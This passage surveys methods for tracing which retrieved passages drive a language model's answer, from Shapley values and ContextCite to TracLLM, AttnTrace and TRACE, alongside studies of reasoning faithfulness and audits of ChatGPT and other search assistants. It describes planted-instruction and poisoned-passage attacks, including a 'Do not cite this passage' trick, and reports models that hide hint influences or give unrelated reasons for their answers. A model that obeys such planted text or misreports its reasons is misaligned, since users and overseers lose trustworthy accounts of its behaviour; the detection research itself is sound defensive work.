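The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players, handles this case better. It adds the passages to an empty context in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability of the answer:

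φ(i) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R with i) − v(R)]

The sum covers every set R of passages that excludes i. Here n is the number of passages, and v(R) is the probability of the original answer when the context contains only the passages in R. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n passages in which exactly the passages in R come before i.

Two pages can be added in only two orders. If the harbour notice comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the tourist-board page adds nothing. In the other order, the tourist-board page accounts for the whole increase. Each page therefore has a Shapley value of one half.

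The Shapley value doesn't show whether the passages are interchangeable. Suppose instead that one page says bicycles go by the harbour ferry and another says the harbour ferry leaves from Pier 6, so the model needs both to answer. Whichever page is added second gets all the credit, so each again averages one half. Testing each passage alone, as well as leaving each one out, distinguishes the two cases.

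| Relationship between two passages | Leave-one-out score of each | Probability of the answer with each alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Jain and Vedam looked for joint effects in 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. They removed two supporting passages, first separately and then together, and measured the fall in F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. On average, F1 fell by 0.205 without one passage, 0.186 without the other and 0.493 without both.

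In seven of the questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. In one of these, about the book series *Animorphs*, the model named the right series when either of the two supporting articles was missing, and a different series when both were. Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary and jointly necessary, but they are redundant, because if the model had needed both, removing either one would have spoiled the answer.

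Such joint effects were small on average. Removing both passages lowered F1 by 0.493, only 0.046 more than the worse of the two single removals for the same question. The worse single removal therefore lowered F1 by 0.493 − 0.046 = 0.447 on average. In most questions, one passage accounted for nearly all of the drop, but it was sometimes the first and sometimes the second. This makes joint effects look larger in the averages, where the joint drop is more than twice either single drop. For example, if one question fails only without its first passage and another fails only without its second, the average loss is 0.5 for each single removal and 1 for the joint removal, although neither question has a joint effect.

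The same figures show that some removals helped. The two single drops add up to 0.391, less than the 0.447 for the worse removal alone, so the milder removal must have raised F1 by 0.056 on average.

### ContextCite

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires every subset of the passages. Five passages have 32 subsets, but 50 have about a million billion. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, tested a random sample of subsets instead and fitted a simple formula to the results. Their method usually works with sentences:

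1. It splits the context into sentences.
2. It creates shortened contexts at random, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. It calculates the probability P of the original answer, or of one statement in it, for each shortened context.
4. It fits a formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that remain.

The formula is

log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

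where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and so on for all d sentences. Each weight w estimates how much its sentence raises the log-odds of the answer. A fitting procedure called LASSO penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

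In one of their examples, 32 shortened contexts were enough to analyze a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 shortened contexts. The 32 extra runs still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the researcher can do them in parallel and reuse them for every statement in the answer. The researcher needs to control the context and see the model's output probabilities, but doesn't need the model's weights.

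Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original statement fell. Across three datasets and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and similarity of meaning. A method based on attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

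ContextCite also ranked the planted instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of the successful attacks it was tested on, although two of the four test sets had only about 20 examples each. One apparent failure may have been correct. A planted string was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the model did refuse, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in a protest. The model also refused to summarise the article without the planted string, so that sentence may well have been the real cause.

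Redundant sentences are a weakness of the method, because the formula assumes that their effects add up. If any one of several sentences is enough for the answer, a given sentence matters only when all the others happen to be removed. This happens half the time with two such sentences and one time in 16 with five. Each of the five therefore gets a sixteenth of the weight it would have as the only source, before LASSO shrinks the weights further. Shapley values would instead give each sentence a fifth. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside some of the shortened contexts and checking whether the formula predicts their results before trusting the weights.

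### TracLLM

Long contexts make every removal method slower, since there are more passages to test and each run takes longer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduced the work by testing groups of passages and discarding the least influential ones. The user chooses how many passages, K, the search should return. With 200 passages and K = 5, it works as follows:

1. The software keeps halving the context until it has more than five groups, which in this case gives eight groups of 25 passages.
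2. It scores each group's contribution to the answer and keeps the best five.
3. It halves those five groups and scores the ten smaller ones.
4. It repeats this until each of the remaining five groups contains a single passage.

This takes six rounds of scoring, with at most ten groups in each. TracLLM scores each group by leave-one-out, by testing the group alone, and by a Shapley estimate from 20 random orders. It doubles the leave-one-out score, then takes the highest of the three. For the Shapley estimate, it averages only the largest 20% of the gains in probability. A passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds a lot when the rest of the chain is present and little otherwise, so averaging all the gains would understate its effect.

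Wang and colleagues tested how well TracLLM and other methods could find planted text. They inserted an instruction five times into long documents from the MuSiQue dataset, and planted five false passages per question in the collection used for Natural Questions. Each method selected five passages as the cause of an answer by Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text.

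| Method | Instructions, precision | Seconds per answer | False passages, precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
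| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because of redundancy. With five copies of an instruction in the context, removing one makes little difference. Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM, because a single planted passage was usually enough to produce the attacker's answer, and it was about 80 to 100 times faster. The Shapley estimate in the table used only five or ten random orders to keep its running time close to TracLLM's. With 20 orders, its precision on the MuSiQue documents rose to 0.95, but it took over half an hour per answer.

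TracLLM's extra work helped it find planted texts that depended on each other. In one attack, the first text stated Bob's favourite phrase and the second told the model to ignore the question and print that phrase. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. When the attack used a single planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the instructions, compared with 84% for testing each passage alone.

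Precision is an indirect measure, because a model doesn't necessarily use a planted passage. Wang and colleagues also removed the five passages that TracLLM returned and reran the questions. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 3%. With three false passages per Natural Questions query, it fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% of answers that contained the attacker's answer without any attack. Together, the removed passages had therefore caused most of the attacker's answers. But TracLLM returns five passages whether or not there was an attack, so someone still has to decide which of them are suspicious.

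In the self-citation test, the researchers showed a model the passages and the finished answer, and asked it which passages had led to the answer. This is much faster than removing passages. GPT-4o did far better than Llama, with a precision of 0.74 on the planted instructions and 0.88 on the false passages. But it appears to have been judging answers that Llama had written. If so, its score reflects how well it could match an answer to the passages, not whether it knew how the answer was produced. GPT-4o was also easy to mislead. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to each false passage, its precision on Natural Questions fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

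TracLLM normally needs the model's output probabilities. For services that return only text, it can compare the wording of the original answer with that of each new answer. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, this version found 90% of planted instructions.

### Attention and gradients

Measurements from inside the model can reduce the number of reruns. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The method gives the model the context and the finished answer, then reads the weights that connect the answer to each passage. A few tokens in an influential passage tend to have most of the weight, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights in each passage.

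Redundancy is a problem here too, because similar passages split a limited amount of attention. Suppose a planted passage gets four times as much attention as all the genuine text combined. If it is the only one, it gets 80% of the total (4 ÷ 5), but if there are five like it, each gets about 19% (4 ÷ 21). AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, which contain fewer copies, and averages the results.

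In a test on HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. (Recall is the share of planted texts that a method finds.) AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. But AttnTrace needs access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't provide. For closed models, Wang and colleagues propose running an open model on the same context and answer. The results show which passages the open model attends to when it processes the answer, but the closed model may have relied on others. Even with the original model, AttnTrace doesn't test whether removing the passages it identifies would change the answer, so a researcher should still remove them and rerun the question.

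TRACE looks for signs of an attack before the model has written anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it for attacks that plant several passages with the same false answer. It works in two phases:

1. For each retrieved passage, TRACE calculates how strongly a small change to each token would affect the probability of a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". This sensitivity is a gradient. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. It keeps the phrases that recur in several passages.
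2. TRACE repeats the calculation with each of those phrases in place of the fixed one. If the same influential tokens again recur across passages, it raises an alert.

The method takes about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 9 seconds for a system that used a language model to judge the passages. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly all the tests. At its strictest, it raised false alarms on 7.7% of clean questions. A user can't get both results at once because they come from different settings. At an intermediate setting, Chen and colleagues report averages of 88.1% detection and 13.2% false alarms. If one question in a hundred were under attack, only about 6% of alerts at that setting would be genuine.

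TRACE can also flag clean passages that agree with one another. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, and tested them with three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests. It detects that several passages push the model toward the same words, but it doesn't detect whether those words are false. Because it runs before the model answers, it also can't show that the model used the passages.

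### Influence that removal tests miss

A removal test can miss a passage that affected a statement through an earlier sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. ContextCite scores the second statement with the first still in place. The model can work out the age from the birth year in its own answer, so removing the passage that gave the year hardly changes the probability of "34". Scoring the whole answer, or generating a new one without the passage, would reveal the connection.

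Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. In another of their examples, the context says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" seems to refer to John. If the model then says that John visits San Francisco, the researcher has introduced a false statement as well as removing a true one. Removing whole passages makes this less likely, but can't show which sentence in a passage mattered.

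These methods also give a low score to a passage that supports a fact the model already knows, such as the encyclopedia entry with the Varnholt Bridge's opening year. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the answer without any context. A high probability would show that the model could have answered from memory, though it may still have used the passage.

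## Models' own explanations and internal measurements

Removing passages takes many runs and requires control of the context. Reading the model's reasoning, or asking the model which passage it used, would be simpler. Reasoning models write intermediate text, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer, and some services display part of it. If that text mentions the harbour notice, an observer might conclude that the model took "Pier 6" from the notice. Researchers have tested this kind of inference by adding material that changes the answer, then checking whether the model mentions that material.

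### Mentions in the reasoning and in the answer

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. For example, one hint presented a wrong option as a professor's opinion, and another presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Young searched the reasoning and final answer in each of these responses for words connected to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

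| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 87.8% of the cases and in their answers in 32.8%, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the mentions. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%.

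Part of this gap comes from very short answers. The models with the largest gaps usually gave a single letter as their final answer, which left no room to name a source. Other answers gave a misleading justification. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 made a medical argument for option B in its reasoning, but chose the hinted option D and defended it with a biological mechanism that did not appear in that reasoning.

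The 87.8% is an uncertain measure of how often reasoning reveals an influence. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long text that ignores the hint, while a paraphrase of the hint might contain none of the keywords. Some of the 10,506 answers may also have been ordinary mistakes. If the models would have answered 15% of the questions wrongly without a hint, and a third of those errors happened to match the hinted option, about 1,750 cases would involve no influence, so an explanation that didn't mention the hint would not be omitting a cause of the answer.

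### Asking for an explanation afterwards

When a model explains an answer afterwards, it generates new text and may not draw on whatever led to the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected item (here, Einstein), which the models included more than 99% of the time. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out that item, for either a hostile reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

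| Model | Item still listed, hostile reason | Reason disclosed | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Across the 30,000 follow-up questions, the models disclosed hostile reasons 8.0% of the time on average and plausible reasons 40.1%. They often gave an unrelated reason instead of the inserted one, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. A language model judged the replies and counted a reply as disclosure only if it presented the inserted reason as the answering model's own. A looser criterion would give higher rates.

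The two reasons had almost the same effect on Qwen3-235B's lists, but the model disclosed the plausible one four times as often. How often a model discloses an influence is therefore a poor guide to how strong the influence was.

The DeepSeek-R1 figures are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing or after every answer. DeepSeek-R1 listed the item in 43.6% of its answers with a plausible reason, so those answers had no omission to explain. If the researchers asked about them too, the disclosure rate among omissions could be as high as 63% (35.3 ÷ 56.4).

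### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation can omit an influence and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests based on hints confuse these incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Many of those texts still affected the answer. Replacing the text with three dots changed more than 20% of answers in many of the tests, and the highest figure was 60%.

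When the reasoning omits the hint, the hint may still have shaped the reasoning, which then led to the answer, or it may have determined the answer directly, and the model wrote the reasoning to fit it. Zaman and Srivastava first tried to distinguish these possibilities by sampling. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k reasoning texts would mention the hint. With a hint from a professor, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. The reasoning rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, however many samples the researchers drew.

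They take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, but it's weak evidence. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87^16) of mentioning it at least once in 16 runs. Repeated sampling shows that a model sometimes mentions the hint, but not how it reached its answer in the other runs.

Their second method, causal mediation analysis, tests the two readings more directly. Let x be the question, r the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, r′ the reasoning it wrote with the hint, and A the hinted answer. Then

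direct effect = P(A | x with hint, r) − P(A | x, r)

indirect effect = P(A | x, r′) − P(A | x, r)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning it produced is supplied. As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 30% with only the hint, and 45% with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35, so much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning text.

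With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts apparently didn't mention the hint. However, the language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that human readers found, so some of the texts may have mentioned it.

Researchers could run the same test on a retrieved passage. Suppose the Varnholt assistant's reasoning says that a visitor with a bicycle may want a central hotel, but never mentions the Hotel Lorne's page. A researcher could give the model this reasoning in a context without the page. If the model still recommends the hotel, the reasoning contributes to the recommendation, which would count against the idea that the model wrote it only as a justification. But someone reading the reasoning would still not learn that the hotel's page led to it, so an incomplete explanation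 can be as unhelpful as an unfaithful one for identifying the passage.

### From hints to retrieved passages

Most of these tests place hints in the user's prompt or in the model's own reasoning, so applying their results to retrieved passages is an inference. Models could mention the passages they use more or less often than they mention these hints. Operators often tell a model to cite its sources, which should make it mention passages more often than it mentions a hint such as a professor's opinion. But a typical context has several passages, so the model has to name the right one rather than just acknowledge that it used one.

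Where the text appears also affects whether a model discloses its influence. In a case study, Hao and colleagues took an instruction to omit Lincoln out of the model's reasoning and put it in the user's prompt, and the model then attributed the omission to the user's request. Retrieved passages are part of the model's input, so the low disclosure rates for text inserted into its reasoning may not apply to them. Jain and Vedam asked models which retrieved passages they had used, but we can't tell from their results how accurate the models' answers were.

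### Probes and activation patching

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for influences that its text never mentions. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these states, such as whether the model will answer from a passage or from its memory. It leaves the model unchanged. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state or the output of one component from the first run into the second, and run the remaining layers. If the model's output changes, the copied part can affect it.

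*How Do LLMs Cite?* uses activation patching to study why Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that supported the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They measured how strongly the model preferred the opening bracket of a citation to the full stop that would end the sentence. The effect of a patch is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (supporting − irrelevant)

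If this preference is +4 with the supporting document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises it from −2 to +1 restores half of the difference (3 ÷ 6), so its score is 0.5.

When the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital, "Uganda" appears in both. Patching the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording is the same in both runs. The model appears to detect that the document and the question share a name, which makes it more likely to cite. This could help explain why citations moved toward planted words in the experiments of Wallat and colleagues.

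The model's state at the answer word had some effect on the citation but wasn't among the strongest influences. It should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The result suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, but the researchers didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't compare the two directly. They also studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

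Many components contribute to the citation. Disrupting one attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, removed more than 60% of the citation preference, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The heads resemble two passages that a model needs together, where removing one has a larger effect than restoring one alone.

### Attention heads that select a document

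In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of four open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters as they chose the best of four web documents for a search query. Adding a promotional instruction to one document changed the model's choice in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then patched individual attention heads, using only cases where the choice had changed and the model had clearly preferred one document both with and without the instruction.

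Very few heads had a large effect. Copying the output of one head from the run without the instruction raised the probability of the original choice by 32 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 27 in Gemma 3 12B and 21 in OLMo 2 7B. In Qwen3 4B, copying the outputs of two heads raised it by 14 and 10 points separately, but by 48 together. Copying only one head at a time would have made these two look much less important than they are.

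These heads seem to copy whichever option they attend to rather than weigh the evidence. In a related test with factual questions and persuasive text, Sun and colleagues changed only where Llama's main head attended. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 when they replaced the head's whole output. The persuasive text therefore changed the answer mostly by shifting this head's attention from one option to another.

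The researchers also trained a small correction to these heads. With it, the model chose the document containing the instruction 29 to 47 points less often. The correction also changed 18% to 32% of the model's choices when no document contained an instruction, so the heads evidently help with ordinary choices too. All these tests required the model to answer with one letter, and an assistant that combines several passages in a paragraph may not depend on the same heads.

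### Predicting a choice and changing it

A measurement that predicts which source a model will follow may be of little use for changing the model's choice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared two such measurements. They chose questions that a model answered from memory, then gave it one passage that agreed with its answer and a nearly identical passage that contradicted it. For each pair, they subtracted one hidden state from the other:

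δ = h(conflicting passage) − h(agreeing passage)

The first measurement is the length of δ, or how far the state moved. The second is δ's position along v, the direction in which these differences varied most across a separate set of questions. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but if v points along the first coordinate, their positions along v are +3 and −3.

The table uses the area under the curve (AUC) to show how well each measurement separated answers that followed the passage from answers that followed memory. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

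| Model and questions | AUC, distance moved | AUC, position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 112 NQSwap questions | 0.960 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 777 ConflictQA questions | 0.978 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 617 ConflictQA questions | 0.975 | 0.903 |

Distance was the better predictor in all three rows. On a second measure, designed for rare outcomes, it was clearly better for Llama but not for Qwen.

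The ranking reversed when Yu and colleagues edited the hidden states. They took 110 questions on which Llama had answered from memory instead of from the conflicting passage, and moved its state along v without changing the prompt. This switched 24 of the answers to the passage's version, while an equally large edit based on the state's size switched none. On questions where the passage and the model's memory agreed, Llama still answered 97.8% correctly after the edit along v, compared with 70.1% after the other edit.

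The edit also affected longer answers. In paragraphs written by OLMo 2 7B, the average share of claims that followed the passage rose from 12.5% to 51.0% when the researchers pushed the state toward the passage, and fell to 4.2% when they pushed it toward memory.

Neither measurement can show where the model got the Varnholt Bridge's opening year when the encyclopedia entry and the model's memory both give 1931, a limit Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Both measurements need a conflicting version of the passage, and in a conflict the answer already shows which source the model followed. Yu and colleagues also tested whether position along a fitted direction could reveal that a model had seen a text in training. The test scored 0.508 for OLMo, close to chance, but it was too small to rule out a weak signal.

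### Readable information and information that determines the output

An accurate probe may detect information that doesn't affect what the model does next. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish instructions from data. Their prompts presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and instructions after training, so a probe that relied only on the marks would fail. The probes still had an AUC of 0.924 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

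The researchers then calculated the direction from the average "data" state to the average "instruction" state, and patched only the part of the state along it. They used 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. In Qwen, patches at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice of tool, although a probe could distinguish instructions from data before the later layers. Patches at layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of the choices.

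The later patches don't show that the model had mistaken data for an instruction, since both requests in each pair were real instructions from the user. The direction must also have carried information that affected the choice of tool. When instructions were planted in simulated workplace messages, editing along the direction left the attack success rate near its starting value of 34.6%. A direction fitted to successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered the rate to 21.2%, but directions fitted in one setting were much less effective in others.

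A probe can read information from a model's internal state even when editing that information doesn't change what the model does. Suppose a simplified state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is +1 for instructions and −1 for data, and the model's next action depends only on *b*. A probe can read *a* perfectly, but changing *a* never changes the action. If *a* and *b* usually rise and fall together, the probe will also predict the action. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that internal directions associated with deception were strongly active when models gave unrelated explanations, but this activity may accompany the explanations without causing them.

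A successful edit shows that the output is sensitive to that change, but not that the model relied on the same information when it wrote the original answer, because the edit can push the model into a state that wouldn't occur in an ordinary run. For the harbour notice, a more convincing test would run the model with and without the notice, then copy one internal state from the run without it into the run with it. If "Pier 6" disappeared from the answer while the rest stayed the same, the replaced state would have been carrying information from the notice that the model needed to name the pier.

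## Observations of deployed search assistants

Outside researchers can't remove the harbour notice from a commercial assistant's context or copy hidden states between its runs, because companies control both. They can only ask questions and record what the service returns. Unlike laboratory experiments, this gives results about products people use, but the results depend heavily on the kind of record they collect.

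### Links, source lists and event streams

The simplest record is the set of links in the answer. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment through the ordinary interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the pages cited in the answers. A detector classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The links omit pages that an assistant retrieved but didn't cite, so this figure can't show whether the assistants avoid AI-generated pages, prefer them, or cite them in proportion to their share of the search results.

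Developers who connect their own software to a model through an API can get longer lists of sources. These lists vary between companies and between one company's interfaces. According to xAI's *Citations*, a guide for developers who use Grok, the "citations" list contains every address the search encountered, including pages that the answer never refers to. The links in the text are a separate item. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a developer's test notes, reports that one of OpenAI's interfaces offers the list of consulted pages and an older one doesn't. A citation's start and end positions show only which part of the answer it is attached to, although OpenAI describes them as the place where the model used the source.

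The third record is the event stream, the series of messages in which ChatGPT's website sends an answer to the browser. Some of them contain the search queries and the pages retrieved. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, saved these messages from their own sessions, but the queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs with GPT-5.3 Instant. When a stream had no final list of citations, they used its groups of references instead. Even when a page appears in the stream, readers can't tell from that how much of its text reached the model.

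An API's source list is a poor substitute for the list shown in the consumer product. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, points out that a consumer product combines a model with other software. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that interfaces and APIs differ in whether they display sources, which pages they display and what types of source they combine. Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's API and to ChatGPT's website, which was using GPT-5.5 Instant. The API returned only 22.5% of the pages that the website cited. Google's search results included 6.4% of them, and the API and Google together covered 26.2%. Matching whole websites instead of exact pages raised the combined figure to 48.7%.

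Results for one consumer product may not apply to another from the same company. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, examined one vendor's index of AI answers. Video and community sites made up a median of 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but no more than 9.2% in Google's Gemini or in ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies on the vendor's data, so the exact figures need confirmation.

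### Logs that list only the cited pages

A source list can also mislead if the provider has filtered it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared search logs with citations in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. For Perplexity's Sonar models, the median was 10 pages logged and 5 cited. For Gemini, the medians were 4 and 0, and for GPT-4o they were 2 and 2.

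According to OpenAI's log, GPT-4o cited nearly every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspected that the log left out pages the model had read without citing. They noted that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages absent from the log, and that OpenAI's consumer interface showed far more page visits in limited testing. Neither observation is conclusive, because the model could have recalled some addresses from training and the consumer product may have searched more than the API did.

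If a log leaves out uncited pages, every page in it will be cited, so an assistant that retrieved 30 pages and cited 3 would have the same log as one that retrieved 3 and cited them all. OpenAI's current lists are longer. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 responses averaged 25.7 source entries and 5.4 citations. But a list that includes some uncited pages may still omit others.

Strauss and colleagues also treated every page in a log as content the model had consumed. They assumed the provider had already removed irrelevant pages, but even a relevant page may have no effect on an answer, as with the encyclopedia entry in the Varnholt example.

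### From candidates to citations in ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues took 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from a public collection of conversations with search assistants. Between March and July 2026, they ran each question 20 times in two settings of ChatGPT's website, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They collected less data for two other settings, which OpenAI withdrew during the collection. The last three columns of the table are averages per run.

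| Setting | Questions | Runs | Search queries | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 32 | 547 | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 | 491 | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT had about 23 main candidates and cited 6.5 pages. The cited pages include some that weren't main candidates, because ChatGPT attaches supporting pages to some of its references. Jiang and colleagues counted a supporting page as cited whenever ChatGPT selected the reference it belonged to, even if users saw no separate link to it, so a count of visible links could be lower.

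In the runs where the queries were available, neither GPT-5.3 Instant nor GPT-5.5 Instant ever searched for the user's exact words. For Chinese questions, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 69.6% of runs. A publisher who checks how its page ranks for a user's exact question is therefore checking a different search from the one ChatGPT runs.

GPT-5.4 Thinking usually searched in several rounds. The "site:" command, which limits a search to a particular website, appeared in 25.1% of its first-round queries and 54.7% of its later ones. If the model chooses a later search because of a page it found earlier, that page can affect the answer without being cited. For example, a travel forum might mention the Varnholt harbour office, and the model might then search the office's website and cite only the ferry notice it finds there. Removing the forum page could remove the ferry from the answer.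 Jiang and colleagues recorded that the searches narrowed but didn't test whether particular pages caused this.

### Variation between runs

Jiang and colleagues compared the candidate pages of different runs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two runs each retrieve 24 pages and share 11, together they retrieve 24 + 24 − 11 = 37 different pages, and the similarity is 11 ÷ 37, or about 0.30.

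For GPT-5.5 Instant, the mean similarity between two runs of the same question was 0.292, so two runs of equal size would share a little under half of their pages. Over 20 runs, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14.

The 44.5% corresponds to about 59 pages spread over 20 runs, or roughly three per run, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the pages in each run were new. The sets of websites had a mean similarity of 0.402 and were more stable than the sets of pages, so ChatGPT often retrieved a different page from the same site.

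A single check can therefore badly misrepresent how often an assistant cites a page. If the assistant cites the page in 30% of runs, one check will miss it 70% of the time, and five independent checks will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7^5). Repeated checks can also mix answers from different models. In two of the sessions that Jiang and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice after 14 and 16 successful runs, so researchers have to confirm which model produced each answer.

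*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Few individual sources can therefore have been necessary for the answers' general content. The sources may have contained the same information, or the model may have relied on what it learned in training. Sources were less consistent for smaller Reddit communities, so an audit of popular topics could overstate how stable a system is.

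### Replaying questions through an API

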